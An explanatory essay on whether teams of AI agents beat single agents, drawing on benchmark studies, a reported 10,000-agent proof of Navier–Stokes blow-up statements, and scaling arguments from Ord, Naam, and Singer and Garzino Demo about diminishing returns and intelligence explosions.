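*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, October 2026) found that teams beat single agents on ProgramBench but cost three to seven times as much. In each of the benchmark's 200 tasks, agents must rebuild a program using its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. In each team, a lead agent divided the work among the others and combined their results. The single agent had a much smaller budget, so the comparison doesn't show whether several separate attempts would have done as well as a team for the same money.

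The study gives better evidence on how to spend money within a team. When GPT-5.6 Sol agents helped only with planning, the team did as well as one that shared out planning, coding and testing, and it cost half as much. Planning here mostly meant running the original program to discover what it did, which many agents can do at once. A GPT-5.6 Sol lead with planners from the cheaper Luna model achieved 47.5% of the gain of an all-Sol team for 13.9% of the additional cost. When Luna agents wrote the code instead, the team did worse than a single Sol agent.

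The computer scientist Diyi Yang says in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them split the coding. She attributes the loss to poor coordination rather than poor coding.

### Why the results differ

The studies tested teams under very different conditions.

| Study | Feedback during the work | What the comparison equalised | Result |
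|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Scores, on most tasks | Number of agents and hours for each | Small teams usually ahead |
| Park and colleagues, ARC-AGI-3 | Completed levels | Number of agents and actions for each | Teams ahead |
| Kim and colleagues | Depends on the task | Total computation | Large gains to large losses |
| Tran and Kiela | None | Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent usually level or ahead |
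| Dylan and colleagues | Responses from the simulation | Model calls during the prompt search | No significant difference |
| Samway and colleagues | Behaviour of the original program | Nothing | Teams ahead at higher cost |

Feedback matters because it gives agents new information to share. In Tran and Kiela's test, every message was based on a question that the single agent could also read, whereas an agent on Wang and colleagues' forum could report the score of an experiment that no other agent had run. One agent could in principle run all the experiments itself, but giving separate agents more time helped little. On node classification, they averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve.

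Park and colleagues also tested agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the official tests run only after the agents have finished. Single agents succeeded on 52.5% of tasks and teams of two on 60.7%, while at least one of two separate agents succeeded on 62.4%. When agents had no reliable scores while they worked, communication gave no advantage over a second attempt. But the 62.4% is coverage, so someone would still have to identify the correct result when only one agent succeeded. The team delivered one finished result, so a user without the tests might still prefer it.

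The budget can reverse the result even when the task and model stay the same. On two ARC-AGI-3 games, Park and colleagues gave a team of five the same total number of actions as one agent, so each member had a fifth as many, and the team did worse on both games. When each member had a full allowance, the team did better than a single agent with five times the usual allowance. Kim and colleagues held total computation fixed, so each agent in a team had less of it. Wang and colleagues gave every team member the full 12 hours, but their comparison still wasn't exactly equal, because team members used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as separate agents, depending on the task.

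The right division of labour also depends on what makes a task difficult. On ProgramBench, the hard part was finding out what the program should do, and extra planners helped most. On Commit0, another benchmark of rebuilding software, the agents start with the file layout and the tests, which already provide much of the plan. Samway and colleagues found that extra agents on Commit0 were most useful for writing the code.

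## Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a question about fluids that mathematicians had failed to answer for roughly 90 years. After 88 hours the agents had a proof. The group was a hundred times as large as the biggest teams in Wang and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI did not repeat the run with fewer agents, so there is only indirect evidence of what the extra agents contributed.

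### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as a continuous substance instead of a collection of molecules. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, counteracts this by smoothing the motion. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Proving any one of four statements would settle it: two (A and B) state that flows always stay smooth, and two (C and D) state that some flow breaks down.

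OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced proofs of C and D. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's energy stays finite throughout. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, speeding up as it shrinks. The terms in the equations become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force remains smooth. A and B concern fluids with no outside force, so proving C and D would not disprove them or show whether a fluid can break down without such a force.

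The agents built on an existing strategy, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They add together an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, to get a solution with a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. But the forces in the layers also added up, and the total force was not smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions. The remaining step was to find a sequence of layers with a smooth total force.

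### How the run went

On September 1, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new internal model since August 28, and it was already significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They set it to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Some groups received statements A and B, and others received C and D, so the researchers did not have to guess the answer in advance.

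The agents first succeeded on an easier problem. Nearly 100 of them worked for about 50 hours and proved that the Euler equations can develop a singularity even without an outside force. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler proof and switched them to a newer version of the model when it became available.

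They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such prompts. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, or at most about 13 million tokens and 270 messages per agent in the successful group. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computation cost several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million.

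People chose the problems, moved the agents and decided when groups should share their findings. According to OpenAI, they supplied little mathematics, since the later prompts drew on the agents' own results.

The rumour was useful because it suggested that a solution was within reach. It concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time. Using several AI models, they had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force by August 22. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method, which he said "almost nobody" else was using. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was released, but it could not rule out that anonymised data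 from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's, while Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method to theirs.

Whoever is right, the 10,000 agents completed a strategy that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published. Two people using AI models, Buckmaster and Alpöge, had come close to the same result. They also had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, though they had been working on these problems for most of a year.

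### Less than ten percent of the credit

Noam Brown, who researches multi-agent AI at OpenAI, gave much more credit to the power of the new model than to the number of agents. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, as quoted in an Understanding AI article on agent swarms. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and thought that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tested this because running thousands of agents is so expensive.

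His opinion carries some weight because he has been the public face of OpenAI's multi-agent work and might have been expected to praise it. But OpenAI sells models, and a result from a better model is good publicity for the next one.

A percentage may also be the wrong way to divide the credit. Suppose that one agent running the new model would not have found the proof in 88 hours, and neither would 10,000 agents running GPT-6 Astra. Then the proof required both the new model and the large number of agents, and there is no obvious way to split the credit between them. To measure each contribution, OpenAI would have to run the new model with fewer agents and an older model with 10,000 agents, and it has not reported doing either.

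The Euler result is a poor substitute for such a test. There, 100 agents solved a famous problem in about 5,000 hours of combined running time, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. But the problems were different, the model improved between the two results, and the Navier–Stokes agents had the Euler proof to work from.

How well agents work in a group also depends partly on the model. Noam Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with messaging tools and shared goals. A more capable model may therefore also gain more from working with other agents.

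### Faster, more numerous or better

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds into a system that performs far better than any existing one. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better.

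These categories help clarify Noam Brown's claim. GPT-6 Astra and the new model differ in quality. Running 10,000 copies of the new model only saved time if one copy would have found the same proof after a few years. If one copy would never have found it, the group did something no member could do, and the gain was collective in a stronger sense.

Either explanation could account for the successful run. Giving small groups more time can help tell the two explanations apart, because a small group should eventually catch up if extra agents only save time.

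### One, ten and a hundred copies of Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a test of this kind with up to 100 agents. According to Understanding AI, going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and adding more agents helped much less. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of groups of 10 and 30, but the smaller groups caught up when given more time.

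Beyond ten agents, then, Anthropic's additional agents mostly saved time. The step from one agent to ten is harder to interpret. It could partly reflect the advantage of small teams over separate agents that Wang and colleagues found, or it could be the range where saving time matters most.

The result may also depend on the tasks. If a task has a maximum score, or the model can reach only a certain level on it, every group will end up with about the same score and the smaller ones will appear to catch up. An unsolved mathematical problem has no partial score to level off, because a group either finds the proof or doesn't.

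### From numbers to speed

Toby Ord, the Oxford researcher, borrowed a formula that economists use for human teams. If N agents work on a task, their speed relative to one agent is

N^λ

where λ is usually between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, twice as many agents finish in half the time. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, because a lower value means that the workers get in one another's way more. According to Understanding AI, Ord estimated λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, about the same as for people.

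Since N agents finish N^λ times as fast, their combined working time is N^(1−λ) times that of a single agent. The table gives both quantities.

| Agents | Speed at λ = 0.5 | Speed at λ = 0.6 | Speed at λ = 0.7 | Total work at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 63 | 126 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 251 | 631 | 40 |

At λ = 0.6, 10,000 agents work about 250 times as fast as one and use 40 times as much computation. One agent would therefore have needed about two and a half years for the Navier–Stokes run, with a range of one to six years for λ from 0.5 to 0.7. A thousand agents would have needed about two weeks and 40% of the computation that 10,000 used, which fits Noam Brown's guess that they might have done nearly as well.

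These figures are rough because Ord's estimate is for a weaker model and not all of OpenAI's agents worked on the problem for the full 88 hours. The calculation also assumes that one agent could keep making progress for years while managing billions of tokens of its own notes, which a group can divide among its members. If a lone agent would lose track of its work, it could not match the group however long it ran.

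λ may be below 1 because agents duplicate one another's work or because some steps cannot start until others have finished. Such steps can matter even when they are rare. If 0.4% of the work has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, 10,000 agents are about 244 times as fast as one, close to the figure for λ = 0.6. But under this assumption no number of agents could be more than 250 times as fast, while the power law with λ = 0.6 gives 1,000 times for 100,000 agents. An exponent measured on small groups could therefore greatly overestimate the speedup from very large ones.

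### The case for sharply diminishing returns

The futurist Ramez Naam argues that people have confused the number of AI researchers with what the additional ones discover. He accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but argues that they do much less to make harder problems solvable. He says this second benefit shrinks very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether.

Returns can diminish at very different rates. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.2, doubling the output takes 32 times as many agents. Logarithmic growth is slower, since each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount. Sub-logarithmic growth is the slowest of the three, since each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Naam interprets the best evidence on larger teams as showing logarithmic or sub-logarithmic growth.

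At least when agents do not communicate, they should follow such a curve, because the best of many normally distributed scores rises slowly as the number of scores grows. The best of ten thousand agents would on average score 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of a hundred and only about six for the best of a billion.

Forecasts of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI designs better AI ever faster, assume much larger gains from adding researchers. Naam cites a model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. With Ord's λ of 0.6, doubling the number of agents makes the work 1.5 times as fast. These differences compound, so after ten doublings, or about a thousand times as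 many researchers, the speed is about 1,000 times the original in Eth and Davidson's model, 14,000 times under Chan's assumption and 64 times with Ord's λ.

Naam also points out that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If experiments grew as a power of tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1. But much of the extra tokens may have gone to work other than experiments, and the supply of chips limits how many experiments a company can run, however many agents it has.

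The argument is weakest in going from today's measurements to conceptual breakthroughs. Most of the tests measure scores on fixed tasks, and Naam acknowledges having less data than he would like. On one of Park and colleagues' ARC-AGI-3 games, teams of five agents often succeeded where all 64 separate agents failed. A curve for separate attempts would not have predicted that, though the result comes from a single game and a weaker model.

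### The case for many different minds

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that breakthroughs are more likely to come from diverse groups of agents than from one superintelligent agent. Singer and Garzino Demo are philosophers, and their evidence comes mostly from the history of science and from mathematical models of research communities.

Singer and Garzino Demo's central argument is that agents that search differently can together reach solutions that none would reach alone. Suppose possible solutions are arranged in a ring, each with a score. One agent looks 1, 5 and 11 places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher score, and eventually stops when none of the three places is better. A second agent that looks 3, 7 and 12 places ahead may still find an improvement, and its move may let the first agent start again. Singer and Garzino Demo cite a theorem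 by Lu Hong and Scott Page that, on sufficiently difficult problems, a diverse group can be expected to outperform a group of experts, because the experts may be better individually but tend to get stuck in the same places.

Diversity also keeps unpopular ideas under study. For decades most researchers attributed stomach ulcers to excess acid, partly because an influential mid-twentieth-century study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few kept working on the bacterial explanation and eventually showed that it was right. In models of research communities, tightly connected groups with similar methods tend to settle on whichever idea looks good first. Groups of partly separate clusters take longer to agree, which leaves more time to find evidence for a better idea.

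Finally, a community can be both careful and bold even if no member is both, because some can stay close to the evidence while others pursue ideas that will probably fail. Singer and Garzino Demo think AI agents should gain at least as much from this as people do, and at a lower cost.

Like their recipe, OpenAI's run used separate groups, contradictory starting assumptions and different approaches, and the groups shared findings only after some time. The proof could be due to this kind of organisation as well as to the model. If so, it would be a mistake to conclude from Noam Brown's remark that one enormous agent, or 10,000 agents in a single conversation, would have done as well.

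However, all the agents ran on the same model, apart from the update during the run. The theorem applies only to agents that get stuck in different places. In the ring example, a thousand copies of the first agent stop where one copy stops. Copies of one model also often make the same mistakes, as the voting experiments showed. Different prompts and random sampling create some variety, but nobody has measured how much OpenAI's groups varied. The evidence for diversity therefore supports mixing different models, or training models to think differently, more than it supports adding copies.

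Groups can also make their members perform worse. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme (2026) argues that we can't infer from humanity's collective intelligence that AI agents will become collectively superintelligent, because human groups are often collectively stupid too. The ulcer story illustrates both, because the same scientific community first neglected the right answer and then found it.

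Naam and the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Naam's measurements mostly concern adding more agents of the same kind, while the philosophers argue for using agents of different kinds. A direct test would compare 1,000 copies of one model with 1,000 agents drawn from several equally capable models, on problems that no single agent can solve.

### When speed can buy capability

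For anyone with a deadline, greater speed can be as useful as greater ability. If one agent would take two and a half years to find a proof that someone needs this week, 10,000 agents may find it in time. This works best in mathematics, where the agents need little besides computers and can check each result before building on it. A two-year drug trial would still take two years even if the team designing it thought 250 times as fast.

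Extra time can't always replace a team, however. Wang and colleagues' separate agents had almost stopped making progress on node classification after six hours.

AI research is the most consequential case because it produces better models. Agents that speed up this research help make the next generation more intelligent, although their own intelligence does not change. Bostrom argued in 2014 that any of his three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

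How quickly this could happen depends on what the research has to wait for. Noam Brown doubts that groups of agents will make AI research 100 times as fast soon, but does not rule out a factor of three. At λ = 0.6, tripling the speed takes only about six times as many agents, and making it 100 times as fast takes about 2,150 times as many. OpenAI has already run groups large enough for that, so the number of agents is probably not the main obstacle. Experiments also take time and chips. If experiments that nobody can shorten take a third of a project's time, even infinitely fast agents would only triple its speed.

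Progress also depends on how research speed grows with the number of agents. Suppose that each doubling of AI software's efficiency takes 10% more research than the last and allows twice as many agents to run on the same chips. At λ = 0.6, each doubling makes research 52% faster, which more than offsets the added difficulty, so progress speeds up. If speed instead grows with the logarithm of the number of agents, going from 1,024 agents to 2,048 makes research 10% faster, the next doubling 9% and the one after that 8%, so progress slows down. Ord's estimate and Naam's reading of the evidence therefore lead to opposite results in this simple model, which ignores the limits on experiments.

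In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated that the real feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research, possibly followed by billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything. Understanding AI adds that λ may rise as companies get better at training agents to cooperate, especially on long tasks like AI research where agents can check their progress.

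So far, AI's measured effect on the pace of its own development is modest. In September 2026, the month of the Navier–Stokes proof, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show AI producing a sustained doubling of that pace.
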